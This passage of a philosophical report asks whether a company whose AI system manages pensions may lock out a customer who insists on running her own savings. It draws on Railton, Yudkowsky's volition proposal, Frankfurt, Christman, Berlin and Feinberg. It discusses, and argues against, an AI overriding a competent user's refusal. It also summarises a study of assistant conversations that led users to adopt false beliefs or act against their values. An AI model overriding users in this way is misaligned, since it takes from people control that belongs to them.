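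Passing Brandt's test does little to justify a desire, however. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, argues that the therapy mainly works on childhood associations, and so separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational. A desire, such as an inherited taste for revenge, might also survive merely because it is too deeply rooted for any fact to shift. So if Mara's desire survives, the debunker can't call it irrational by Brandt's standard, but Mara hasn't shown that control is worth having.

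### What would an informed self advise?

Peter Railton's version replaces the therapy with an adviser. In "Moral Realism", a 1986 paper reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), he compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet, because both depend on how the person and the thing are made. But a person's wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought, so they are a poor guide to what is good for her.

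*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Railton's remedy, which is to imagine giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, so that he becomes A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual situation, rather than what he wants for himself.

The investing course from the last section shows the difference. A fully informed Mara has no use for the course because she has nothing left to learn, but she may still want the actual Mara to take it. Similarly, she may have no interest in choosing funds herself, but the question is what she wants for the actual Mara, who is 58, lacks her knowledge and likes to run her own affairs.

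This informed Mara knows how large the pension would be in each future, how the actual Mara would spend her evenings, and how she would feel about the company after a lockout. She knows the system would get better returns, but she may still not want it to take over, because people who know the best answer don't always want someone else to be handed it. A woman who has finished a crossword may still want her friend to solve it without help. The informed Mara may want the actual Mara to keep the account, mistakes included, because it keeps her alert, or simply because she wants her to run her own life.

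Railton's procedure doesn't rule out that last, non-instrumental reason. Full information corrects mistaken beliefs, and sound reasoning corrects a poor choice of means, but neither requires anyone to stop wanting control for its own sake. They also don't guarantee that Mara will keep wanting it. If the account would take up most of her weekends for the next ten years and bring her little besides worry, her informed self may well want her to hand it over.

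### What would count as evidence?

Researchers can't make anyone fully informed, but they could run partial versions of both tests. The premium experiments already do part of this, because some participants knew what control was costing them and still paid for it. But no one asked them to spend weeks thinking about that cost, or about why people might want control.

An experiment closer to Brandt's test would measure people's control premiums and then divide them into two groups. One would repeatedly review the evolutionary story, the money they gave up to keep control, and what tends to happen to people who lose it. The other would spend the same time on an unrelated subject. If the premium fell almost to zero in the informed group and stayed there, the debunker would have good evidence that people lose the desire for control once they know the facts. If it barely changed, that would be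 evidence for Mara's side. The material would have to cover the disadvantages of losing control as well as those of keeping it. Otherwise, the experiment would test only whether people respond to one-sided persuasion.

The best available substitute for the informed adviser in Railton's test is someone who has lived both ways. Researchers could ask retirees who managed their own savings for years before handing them over what they would have wanted for their earlier selves. Many might say they wish they had handed them over sooner. This would favour the company but not settle the question, because people who have stopped making decisions may also stop missing them. It would help to also ask people who had switched from delegating to managing their own savings. If both groups recommended the arrangement they ended up with, their advice would probably reflect habit more than knowledge.

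### An AI that acts on informed wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for building AI on this idea. Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligent system should try to do, assuming its designers already knew how to give it a stable goal. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B.

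Most questions would be much harder than this, and the system would have to work out what a greatly changed Fred would want. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how much to trust the answer. Spread is how unpredictable the answer is. Muddle is how far Fred's wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain both if he got a banana and if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the present Fred, and it ranges from answers he would readily agree with once they were explained to answers he would find incomprehensible.

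Under the full proposal, the system would act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes largely agree, and if they didn't agree on anything, the project should fail visibly and safely. The proposal pools everybody's wishes and isn't a plan for managing one woman's pension. Yudkowsky meant it only as a starting point, which could be replaced if a better-informed humankind would want something else.

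He emphasised people's control over their own lives. One of his stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, and he called the world of the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all harm but care nothing for their liberty, a lost future. He hoped the system would settle on a few background rules that people could learn and use, rather than optimise every detail of their lives. He guessed that people would want it to provide emergency first aid but not to decide their futures. He expected people to vote on matters directly once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

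Yudkowsky also suggests that the system should act more readily on an informed "don't" than on an informed "do". Preventing one disaster requires less agreement, and less certainty about what people would want, than steering them towards one particular future. In the two cases at the end of the last section, blocking Mara's payment to a fraudster prevents a single disaster, while running her savings for the next thirty years steers her towards a particular future and would need a much stronger justification.

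Yudkowsky is stricter still about people acting for each other. He thinks a helpful person should act on a guess about a friend's volition only as far as the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper shouldn't act on the guess, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Mara has also heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky has a personal reason to care about this. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

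But Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a superintelligence. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because Fred insisted, he would not call that help. He also accepts that a system acting on pooled wishes might coerce people whose own informed wishes were different. When a correspondent objected, he declined to write a bill of rights into the system, because he thought that would impose the programmers' own morality on everyone. At most, they could appoint a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the system off. So in his proposal, people keep control of their lives only if humankind would turn out to want that.

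Under a further clause, the system should count only the desires a person would want it to count. A debunker might expect Mara to exclude her desire for control once she learned its history, but she might just as well exclude her desire for a larger pension.

### When the informed self would let go

The idealised-preference view supports Mara's refusal if an informed Mara would want her actual self to keep the account. But if an informed Mara would want her to give it up, the view implies that keeping it is bad for her. The company could then claim that locking her out gives her what she really wants.

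This claim depends on treating two different wishes as the same. The informed Mara may want the actual Mara to hand over the account and still be appalled if the company took it. A man may want his brother to sell his motorbike without wanting anyone to steal it. Railton's adviser has to consider Mara as she is, including her distress at being locked out and her likely distrust of the company afterwards. To justify an override, the company would have to show that the informed Mara wants it to take over even though the actual Mara refuses, and evidence that she would delegate if informed doesn't show this.

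In some cases the informed self would want even this. But the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that this kind of thinking can let rulers bully and oppress people in the name of their real selves. People often divide themselves into a higher, rational self and a lower one that follows impulse, and think of the rational self as the real one. A ruler can then claim to know what the real self wants, and treat any protest as coming from the lower self. Some rulers have identified the real self with something larger than the person, such as a nation, a class or a church.

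Berlin accepted that it can sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good. He objected to the further claim that they have unknowingly willed it and so are not being coerced. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

The company can accept Berlin's point and still argue that a lockout would be best for Mara although she doesn't want it. That argument is honest, and she can answer it. But the company may not also claim that she has agreed. Calling idealised preferences what a person "wants" does little harm in Fred's case, since he will be delighted when he opens box B. But the more the informed self differs from the actual one, the more disagreement this use of "wants" hides.

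### The rational agent inside

Economists who study human error have a related method called preference purification. When someone's choices seem inconsistent, these economists try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and treat the answer as her true preference. Sunstein and Thaler rely on something like this when they say that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves.

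Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there may be no true preference to find. In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, some students received a mug and said what price they would sell it for. Others said how much money they would take instead of a mug. The median was $7.12 for the first group and $3.12 for the second, although both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money. It seems irrational for the wording to make such a difference, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

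According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats each person as a rational inner agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them. Economists explain the shell in detail, but they just assume that the inner agent has complete preferences, without explaining why it would or how it reasons.

To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still not rank one above the other. If he doesn't, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making a mistake. Joe would then have no hidden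 preference that a cafeteria manager could discover.

Mara's attachment to her account could be like this. She refused to hand it over to the system, but if the system had managed it from the start, she might also have refused an offer to manage it herself. The company could say that her actual refusal is a bias and that a purified Mara would delegate. She could reply that the hypothetical refusal is the biased one, because she would have made it out of inertia. The proponent in the Cosmos Institute's reconstruction faces the same difficulty, because he or she calls the preference for autonomy a bias and so has to say what standard it departs from.

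Some choices are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call it a mistake when energy customers pay more for exactly the same product. In reply to their general criticism of purification, *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* argues that purification need not assume a psychologically implausible inner agent if economists rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. But there is usually more than one way to make a set of attitudes fit together. Mara could become consistent by delegating in both situations or by keeping control in both.

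### Can an informed self speak for Mara?

Philosophers have raised three further problems, each of which concerns the informed self's right to be heard.

In a 1994 paper, Sobel doubted that one person could be fully informed about every life open to her, because the order of experiences changes what they are like. For example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her first. Similarly, an informed Mara might find supervision stifling if she had sampled independence first, or independence frightening if she had sampled supervision first. If these two versions of Mara know everything that can be known and still give different advice, it is unclear whose advice reflects what Mara would want.

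A reply to *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about this argument, suggests that such lives may not be comparable. It also suggests studying whatever makes people's desires change as they learn more, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, and then considering those things directly. This is a sensible way around the problem, but it no longer relies on what a fully informed person would want, and it includes autonomy from the start.

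Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and an ideal adviser may care about quite different things, according to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. For example, someone might freely point out her friends' faults with no idea how much this hurts them. Her adviser must have empathy to understand the hurt, so the adviser's wishes will reflect that empathy, and she may not care about them. In the same way, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to. Mara's adviser must likewise be able not to mind supervision in order to know what not minding it is like. It is hard to see why that should count against Mara's view, since she does mind.

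Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Fully appreciating a life usually requires being a certain sort of person, so an adviser who could appreciate every life would have to be so adaptable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference among them.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to accounts that require people to know everything about their options, and that she might accept one that required them to know only what they are capable of knowing. Rosati also complains that these accounts identify people with their current motives and so can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers this by proposing to count people's ideals among their motives.

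Both replies make the theory more plausible but less useful to the company. If Mara's ideals count, so does her ideal of an independent life. And if her informed self knows only what Mara could know, the two have little to disagree about, because Mara already understands the risk and knows that the system would probably do better. In Yudkowsky's terms, the most defensible informed self is only a short distance from the real person. Rosati's objections are strongest against a self distant enough to overrule Mara.

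David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, which Sobel sets out at length, challenges the view that what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she were fully informed. Enoch argues that defenders of this view have no good reason to prefer her informed desires to her actual ones, unless they admit to revising our ordinary idea of value. He compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery before checking the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's desires if they are meant to detect what is good for her independently of them, but defenders of the view hold that her desires make things good for her.

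Sobel answers that the correction concerns ordinary facts about what each option is like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester gives her water between flavours and makes sure she hasn't just brushed her teeth, but doesn't need a theory about which flavour she ought to like. A desire based on a false picture of something is not a desire for that thing as it is, so a view that gives authority to desires has good reason to prefer informed ones. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

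Sobel's answer seems right for pineapple and ice cream. For Mara, it supports a trial. She knows what it is like to run the account, but perhaps not to let the system run it. She could hand it over for six months, with the power to take it back, and then decide with a more accurate picture of both. If the company cares about what she would want with better information, it should offer her this trial before considering anything stronger.

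### From what is good for her to what others may do

Suppose the company overcomes these difficulties and establishes that an informed Mara would want the system to run her savings. It has then learned something about what is good for her, but it still doesn't know what it is permitted to do about it.

Yudkowsky lists several things that someone who knew where the diamond was could do. They could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, burn box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his own mistake and learn from it. All of these are compatible with the fact that Fred would want box B if he knew, so we need some other reason to choose between them. Some of the possible reasons concern how people are allowed to treat Fred.

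People who use idealised preferences often keep the two questions apart. Infante and colleagues note that the philosopher Daniel Hausman endorses using purified preferences to measure welfare, but has serious reservations about using nudges to satisfy them. Yudkowsky writes that his system's conclusions would have no moral authority, and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match them. *On the limits of idealized values* similarly argues that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them.

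Guessing what someone would want if informed is most useful when we can't ask them. Infante and colleagues describe a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. That doctor has to act on some view of what the patient would want, whereas Mara is awake and has said no.

The woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart is awake too. Her informed self would probably want her to call off the wedding. If her friends know this, they have an excellent reason to talk to her, perhaps more than once, but that doesn't give them permission to lock her in her room on the wedding day.

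## What if people still endorse the desire after learning its origin?

The woman's friends could instead tell her what they know about her sweetheart and see what she decides. Similarly, the company could explain to Mara why natural selection probably gave people a desire for control, and then ask whether she still wants to run her own account. On one view, her answer is what matters, not an imaginary adviser's. This is the idea of reflective endorsement, in which a person approves of one of their own desires after considering it, including where it came from.

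### Making a desire one's own

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires (to do things) from second-order desires (to have certain desires). Course notes from Pomona College summarise his examples. A doctor who treats addicts may want to feel their craving so that he can understand it, without wanting it to make him take the drug. An unwilling addict has the craving but wants it not to move him. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. Another addict has the same craving but has never cared which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called this addict a "wanton", a term he also applied to animals, young children and some adults.

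In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) adds that merely having a desire doesn't give a person any reason to satisfy it. It only raises the question of whether to accept the desire as his own. A father who is horrified by a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves has no reason to do it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. But someone who accepts a desire, even with weary resignation, gives it some place among his priorities.

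Frankfurt holds that whether a desire is one's own depends on "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves", not on the desire's origin. So Mara can make an evolved desire her own by accepting it, just as she could disown a habit she had deliberately cultivated.

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, gives origins a larger role. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a trait only if she would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Being alienated from a trait means wanting to reject and resist it, and experiencing it as an outside force. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, it was never autonomous. But disliking a trait's history is not enough to count as being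 alienated from the trait. A man may think his parents were too strict and still be content with how he turned out. Mara might likewise find natural selection brutal and be glad of the independence it gave her.

Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an earlier version of Christman's account, in which the test is whether the person resisted the desire's development, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention. That test makes little sense for a desire that developed over millions of years. In the later version, the test is only how she regards the desire now that she knows its history.

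Christman's condition also sets a fairly low bar, since someone can be free of alienation from a desire without wholeheartedly approving of it. In *Autonomous by Default*, Quante (2013) criticises Christman for replacing identification with this weaker condition. The dispute matters for people who merely put up with wanting control, but Mara would pass either test if she is glad to be independent.

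### Would the motive survive its explanation?

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, asks a similar question about morality. The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville had suggested, at least ironically, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard thinks this could reasonably explain how morality came about. But she worries that people who believed it would lose their commitment to morality, because nobody would give up what they most wanted just to help a politician keep order.

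Korsgaard finds in David Hume and Bernard Williams the view that our moral motives have authority over us if we still endorse them after learning their true explanation. She goes on to defend a Kantian view, and she is writing about morality, but the same test works for the desire for control.

Mandeville's story is damaging because it reveals a schemer who benefits from our good behaviour. Step 1 of the argument against Mara involves no schemer, only the claim that people came to want control because it tended to help them. If she learned instead that she enjoys managing her account because a stockbroker spent twenty years flattering people who pick their own shares, she might well be disgusted and stop.

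Mara has to do much less here than she did under the idealised preferences in the last section. She only has to hear where her desire came from and decide what she thinks of it, without knowing every fact or imagining every life open to her. The company can find out what she decided by asking her. Christman's condition is partly hypothetical, since it also covers people who have never reflected, but it concerns how they would react from their own point of view, with their existing character and limited self-knowledge.

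Christman accepts that this self-knowledge is often poor. People tend to take credit for their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, and misidentify their own motives. A system with all of Mara's records might predict her behaviour better than she could. But Christman distinguishes two reasons for letting people speak for their own values: they may know those values best, or it may be up to them to say what they are committed to. Better prediction weakens only the first reason, because when Mara says she wants to keep the account, she is taking a position as well as reporting a fact about herself.

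### A dilemma for the debunker

Suppose the company tells Mara the debunking story accurately and puts no pressure on her. She may respond in either of two ways:

- She still wants control. The story has then not discredited the desire by her lights.
- She disowns the desire. She can then delegate, and nobody needs to override her.

In neither case does the story help to justify a lockout.

The debunker can object that "by her lights" is a low standard. A man who learns that he expects rain only because of a coin toss, and goes on expecting it, is being unreasonable however comfortable he feels. People can also endorse desires that they would be better off without. This is right, and it means that Mara's endorsement doesn't prove that control is worth having. But the debunker offered the origin of the desire as the reason to disregard it. If Mara has considered that reason and it hasn't moved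 her, the debunker has to show that she responded badly, and telling her the story again won't do this. (On Schechter's suggestion that a desire is fitting if the person ratifies it, she has just ratified hers.)

People who disown the desire may also still refuse to delegate. Mara might stop valuing control for its own sake but still dislike the company's fees or prefer a rival's system. She would have one fewer reason to refuse, but the company would still need her consent.

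### People who don't fit neatly

Many people have never thought about why they want control. Frankfurt says that we accept our own desires by default, usually without noticing, so on his view these people's wishes count even if they have never examined them. Christman is stricter, and holds that someone isn't autonomous with respect to a trait she would repudiate on reflection, even if she never reflects. A debunker could use this to claim that most customers would disown their desire for control if they thought about it, and that the company may treat them as if they had. But the claim about customers is a prediction, which the company can test by telling them where the desire came from.

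Some people will refuse to hear where their desire for control came from, and they may have a good reason. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, her partner may be shaken. Someone required every three months to defend her wish to run her own life might be shaken too. So refusing to re-examine a commitment is poor evidence that it would not survive re-examination.

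People who waver raise a more practical difficulty. After a bad month in the markets, Mara may wish she had never cared about managing her money, and by Thursday she may be enjoying her spreadsheets again. Suppose she is in the mood to delegate on one random day in fifty. If the company asks her on each of 250 working days and acts on the first yes, the chance that it gets the account within the year is:

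1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the company asks Mara on only two dates, fixed in advance and some weeks apart, and needs a yes both times, the chance of getting both is 1 in 2,500. A company that wanted to know what Mara endorses would use something like this second method and make the arrangement easy to undo.

The dilemma is weakest for people who reject their desire for control but can't act on that rejection. Imagine another customer, Daniel, who thinks his need for control is ruining his retirement. Every spring he signs the delegation form, cancels it the next morning and despises himself for it. Like the unwilling addict, he keeps giving in to a desire he rejects, even though he is formally able to delegate.

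The company could ask Daniel whether he wants it to ignore his next cancellation for a month. If he agrees, he has authorised the help himself. If he can't bring himself to agree, the claim that override is unnecessary is false in his case. But the case for overriding him would rest on his own rejection of the desire, so it wouldn't apply to Mara, who has not rejected hers.

Even Daniel's rejection might be mistaken. In Christman's example from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude reflects on his feelings for his cousin Sue and concludes that they are only friendly. But he breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving, and his emotions are more accurate than his reflection. Daniel may have disowned his desire because his family have told him for years that it is vain. That possibility is a reason to keep any arrangement with him short.

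Children and people who lack capacity fall outside the dilemma because they can't reflect on where their desires came from. When a four-year-old wants to cross a busy road alone, her parents may stop her because she doesn't understand traffic. The evolutionary origin of her desire for control can't be the justification, because Mara's desire has the same origin and overriding her would then be justified too. The same reasoning applies to a man with severe dementia, though others can follow any wishes he expressed earlier about how to manage his affairs.

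### Approval at the time and afterwards

So far, this report has treated a yes from Mara as her considered view. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people always approve later of what they approved at the time. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next.

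Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts the rates at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. For business and finance, the category closest to Mara's savings, Anthropic's chart shows about 1.2%. In a typical case involving actions, someone asks what to write to a partner, apparently sends Claude's message word for word, and comes back to ask what to say next.

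For users' opinions, the researchers turned to a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up with the average for the whole sample:

| What the conversation might distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
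| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, which would explain why they still gave good ratings.

This is weaker evidence that people changed their minds than it first appears. The researchers found many of the cases in the last column by looking for expressions of regret, so the low ratings there are unsurprising. The two columns also don't follow the same people over time. Users chose whether to leave a rating, the study covers only one company's assistant, and the researchers saw single conversations, not what happened in the following weeks. The AI classifications were imperfect too, though more than 95% came within one severity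 level of a human's. The study shows that some people are pleased to hand over a decision and that some regret it, but not how often people who are pleased at first come to regret it.

These users asked Claude what to do and usually took its answer, and nobody overrode them. The study therefore bears on delegation and on how much weight to give quick agreement. Sharma and colleagues don't treat all deference as harmful, since adults sometimes choose to defer. They also leave open the possibility that the high ratings reflect a lasting desire to do so.

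The users who kept their false beliefs also show that lasting approval isn't enough. If the company falsely told Mara that scientists had proved her desire for control to be a malfunction, she might disown the desire, delegate, and be grateful for years. But she would be reacting to a lie, so we couldn't infer from her reaction what she thinks of the desire's real origin.

### Binding one's later self

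In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Problem gamblers do something similar when they ask a casino to turn them away. In both cases, others override a person's later wish, but the person authorized them to do so in advance.

Mara might want an arrangement like this if she had sold all her shares in a panic in 2008 and regretted it. She could let the system run her account on condition that it makes her wait 30 days before taking it back. If the market crashed and she demanded the account that afternoon, the system would return it only if she still asked for it after 30 days. The delay would separate a panic from a change of mind without anyone having to judge in the moment which it was.

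An agreement for life is much harder to justify. Suppose Mara signs one at 58, and at 70, calm and well informed, wants her account back. She reflected on the decision both times, and at 70 she has twelve years' experience of the arrangement, so reflective endorsement gives no reason to prefer her earlier view. Odysseus's case is different because he predicted the song would take away his judgement, and needed the ropes only while the ship was within earshot. Mill, in *On Liberty*, refused to recognise contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom once to give up every later use of it. Giving up control of a pension is much less serious, but his reasoning applies more strongly the more of a person's life an agreement covers.

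A binding period is easiest to defend if Mara asked for it, it is short, and it guards against a particular lapse she foresaw. It also helps if someone other than the company can release her, since the company earns fees as long as she stays. An open-ended delegation should be revocable.

Another reason for this is that an AI system, unlike a mast, may change. The company may replace the model behind its service several times in a few years, and Mara never agreed to trust the replacements. She may change as well. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by design* that AI decision support can erode people's autonomy because it can shift their values without their noticing and because they lack reliable signs of when it has failed. A yearly review could help with both problems if it let Mara see what the system had done differently from her and decide whether to continue. She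 would also need to keep enough skill to take the account back.

### Is the endorsement just more evolution?

A debunker can reply that Mara's endorsement is worth no more than the desire itself. Creatures that evolved to want control probably also evolved to approve of wanting it, and Mara has spent her life among people who praise independence. When she learns where her desire came from and says she is glad to have it, her gladness may come from the same causes. The Pomona notes raise a related difficulty for Frankfurt, who stops at second-order desires. If a desire needs approval from a higher one, the higher one seems to need approval too.

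This reply is good if Mara has only a desire for control that approves of itself. Korsgaard attributes to Hume the idea that a faculty has authority if it approves of itself on reflection. Hume thought that our moral sense passes this test, but that we lose confidence in our understanding the more we use it to examine its own reliability. But some desires seem to pass the test too easily, since a domineering man may be delighted to learn how domineering he is.

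Korsgaard thinks Hume got the idea from Francis Hutcheson, who had faced the objection that a moral sense's approval of itself would be trivial. Hutcheson answered that we can also judge our moral sense from the point of view of benevolence or self-interest. But we can't ask whether something is good without taking some point of view from which things seem good or bad.

Mara can follow his advice by considering her desire for control in light of her love for her children, her wish for a quiet old age and her hatred of being a burden. If the desire makes her impossible to live with, she may come to want less of it. If she still approves of it, the debunker can say that evolution produced these other attitudes too, but the debunker's own point of view has the same kind of history.

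Christman stops the regress differently. He requires that nothing distort the person's reflection so badly that its result is guaranteed. His examples of such distortion include drugs, torture, intimidation and an education that leaves people hardly able to ask questions. Evolution doesn't guarantee that people will endorse control, since more than a quarter of the participants in the online experiment by Freundt and colleagues paid to have someone else choose. A company that praised Mara every week for giving up control might come closer to guaranteeing an answer. So a debunker has a stronger argument if they appeal to particular influences rather than to evolution. That would require evidence about Mara's own life, and the same inquiry could also discredit the consent of customers who delegated.

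The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2016 that debunkers face the same regress. Yeo's *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments* sets out her argument before answering it. To show that a process fails to track moral truth, a debunker has to rely on some moral judgements, just as someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders has to be able to recognise spiders too. If those judgements are similar to the ones under attack, the debunker has to check them as well, which requires further judgements that also need checking, and so on without end.

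The case against Mara relies on the judgement that only outcomes are worth having, which is as open to debunking as her approval of control. If Mara's view counts only once she proves that nothing improper influenced it, the debunker's judgement must meet the same standard.

Yeo thinks debunkers can escape the regress, and one way is by finding a factual mistake. For example, people seem to attribute less pain to outsiders than to members of their own group, and some feel sympathy for robots, so moral judgements based on sympathy may be wrong because of errors about who is in pain. A similar argument would work against a customer who wants control because she overestimates her returns, but Mara doesn't overestimate hers.

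Another way is to rely on a principle that seems true as soon as one understands it. In one experiment, people's verdicts on a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, depended on which cases they had read first. Reading order surely can't change whether an act is permissible, so something had gone wrong with their verdicts. It is much less obvious that the object of a desire can have only instrumental value if the desire evolved because it was useful. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it was useful, but that doesn't seem to make children valuable only as a means to something else.

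Yeo also argues that debunking can succeed even if the regress is real. That may be true of debunking in general, but the case against Mara would still need a separate premise about the value of control.

Perhaps neither Mara nor the debunker can prove whether control is valuable. That doesn't help the company, which needed the evolutionary debunking argument to remove Mara's objection. If the argument is inconclusive, her refusal counts for as much as it did before.

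## Is it wrong to override someone even when it does them good?

Mara's refusal might matter even if control did her no good. Suppose she goes away for a week after telling a neighbour who has a spare key not to fix her dripping tap. He lets himself in and fixes it anyway. She has saved the price of a plumber, but most people would say he wronged her, without needing to know why she cared about the tap.

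Several philosophers explain what is wrong with paternalism by how one person treats another, not by whether the second person ends up worse off. If they are right, the company might still have no permission to lock Mara out even if the debunker proved that control is worth nothing to her.

### Sovereignty over one's own life

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the best-known of these accounts in *Harm to Self* (1986). He compared a competent adult to a sovereign state. One country may not send its engineers uninvited to run a neighbour's railways, even if it could run them better. A person's territory includes her body, her privacy, her property and major decisions about her life, such as what work to do and whom to marry.

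Feinberg rejected both deriving a person's right to decide from her own good, as Mill's argument from knowledge does, and weighing the right against that good. He thought the right comes first, even when she uses it to make herself worse off. He also thought personal sovereignty was all or nothing, so even a small, harmless intrusion violates it.

Mara's right to run her account doesn't depend on why she wants to run it or how much she wants to, so she would still have it if the account bored her. Feinberg did require that her choice be voluntary, which would matter if she were drunk or confused, but she is neither.

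### The insult in knowing better

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong look at the paternalist's attitude instead. For Shiffrin (2000), a paternalist puts her own judgement or agency in place of another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because she thinks her own is better. For Quong (2011), a paternalist tries to benefit someone because of a negative judgement about that person's ability to run their own life. He thinks this denies people the standing of free and equal adults, who can form and pursue a plan of life.

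These accounts explain why paternalism can offend even when nobody loses any liberty. In an example of Quong's, a friend asks you for a loan, and you feel certain he would spend it on something harmful, such as drugs. You don't have to lend him anything, and refusing leaves him as free as he was before. But refusing for his own good may still insult him.

They fit Mara's case less well than one might expect. She already agrees that the system would probably get better returns, so the company can hardly insult her by believing the same.

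David Enoch raised a more general version of this problem in 2016. According to van Oosterum's *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024), Enoch sees nothing wrong with holding a true belief that someone's choice will harm them, but thinks the wrong may lie in acting on it. When the friend asks what business it is of yours how he spends the money and you ignore the question, you deny the value of his autonomy over his own life.

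Enoch uses Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some other reason. In Raz's example, a banker named Ann has to decide about an investment after an exhausting day. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own opinion of the investment, though it doesn't make the investment any worse. Similarly, Mara's autonomy gives the company a reason not to act on the fact that the larger pension would be good for her, though it doesn't make the pension any smaller.

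Daniel Groll has a similar view. He imagines a doctor who treats a patient's refusal of an operation as one more fact about what would be good for the patient. The patient could reasonably be annoyed, since the refusal should have made what would be good for them irrelevant to the decision. On Groll's view, counting Mara's objection as a loss of 4 points was the same mistake.

### Authority and permission

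Stephen Darwall argued that a financial adviser has no standing to demand obedience from a client. He bases much of morality on people's authority to make claims on one another. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. One reason for him to move is that you are in pain, which would equally be a reason for a bystander to pull him off. Another is that you are entitled to demand that he move. Darwall thinks paternalists may be right about what would benefit us, but neglect the second kind of reason by failing to recognise our authority to insist on making certain choices ourselves.

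On this view, the system could return Mara's account and still not respect her, if it did so only because it estimated that her distress now outweighed the extra income. It would be reacting to a change in her condition, as a thermostat reacts to a cold room.

The most recent account is by Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (Parry, 2026), he argues that we have a right to control how others use our good, just as we have a right to control how they use our bodies and property. Others "use" our good when they justify an action by saying that it benefits us. In an earlier talk with the same title, Parry (2024) concluded that when we reject a beneficial intervention, others may not appeal to those benefits to justify it.

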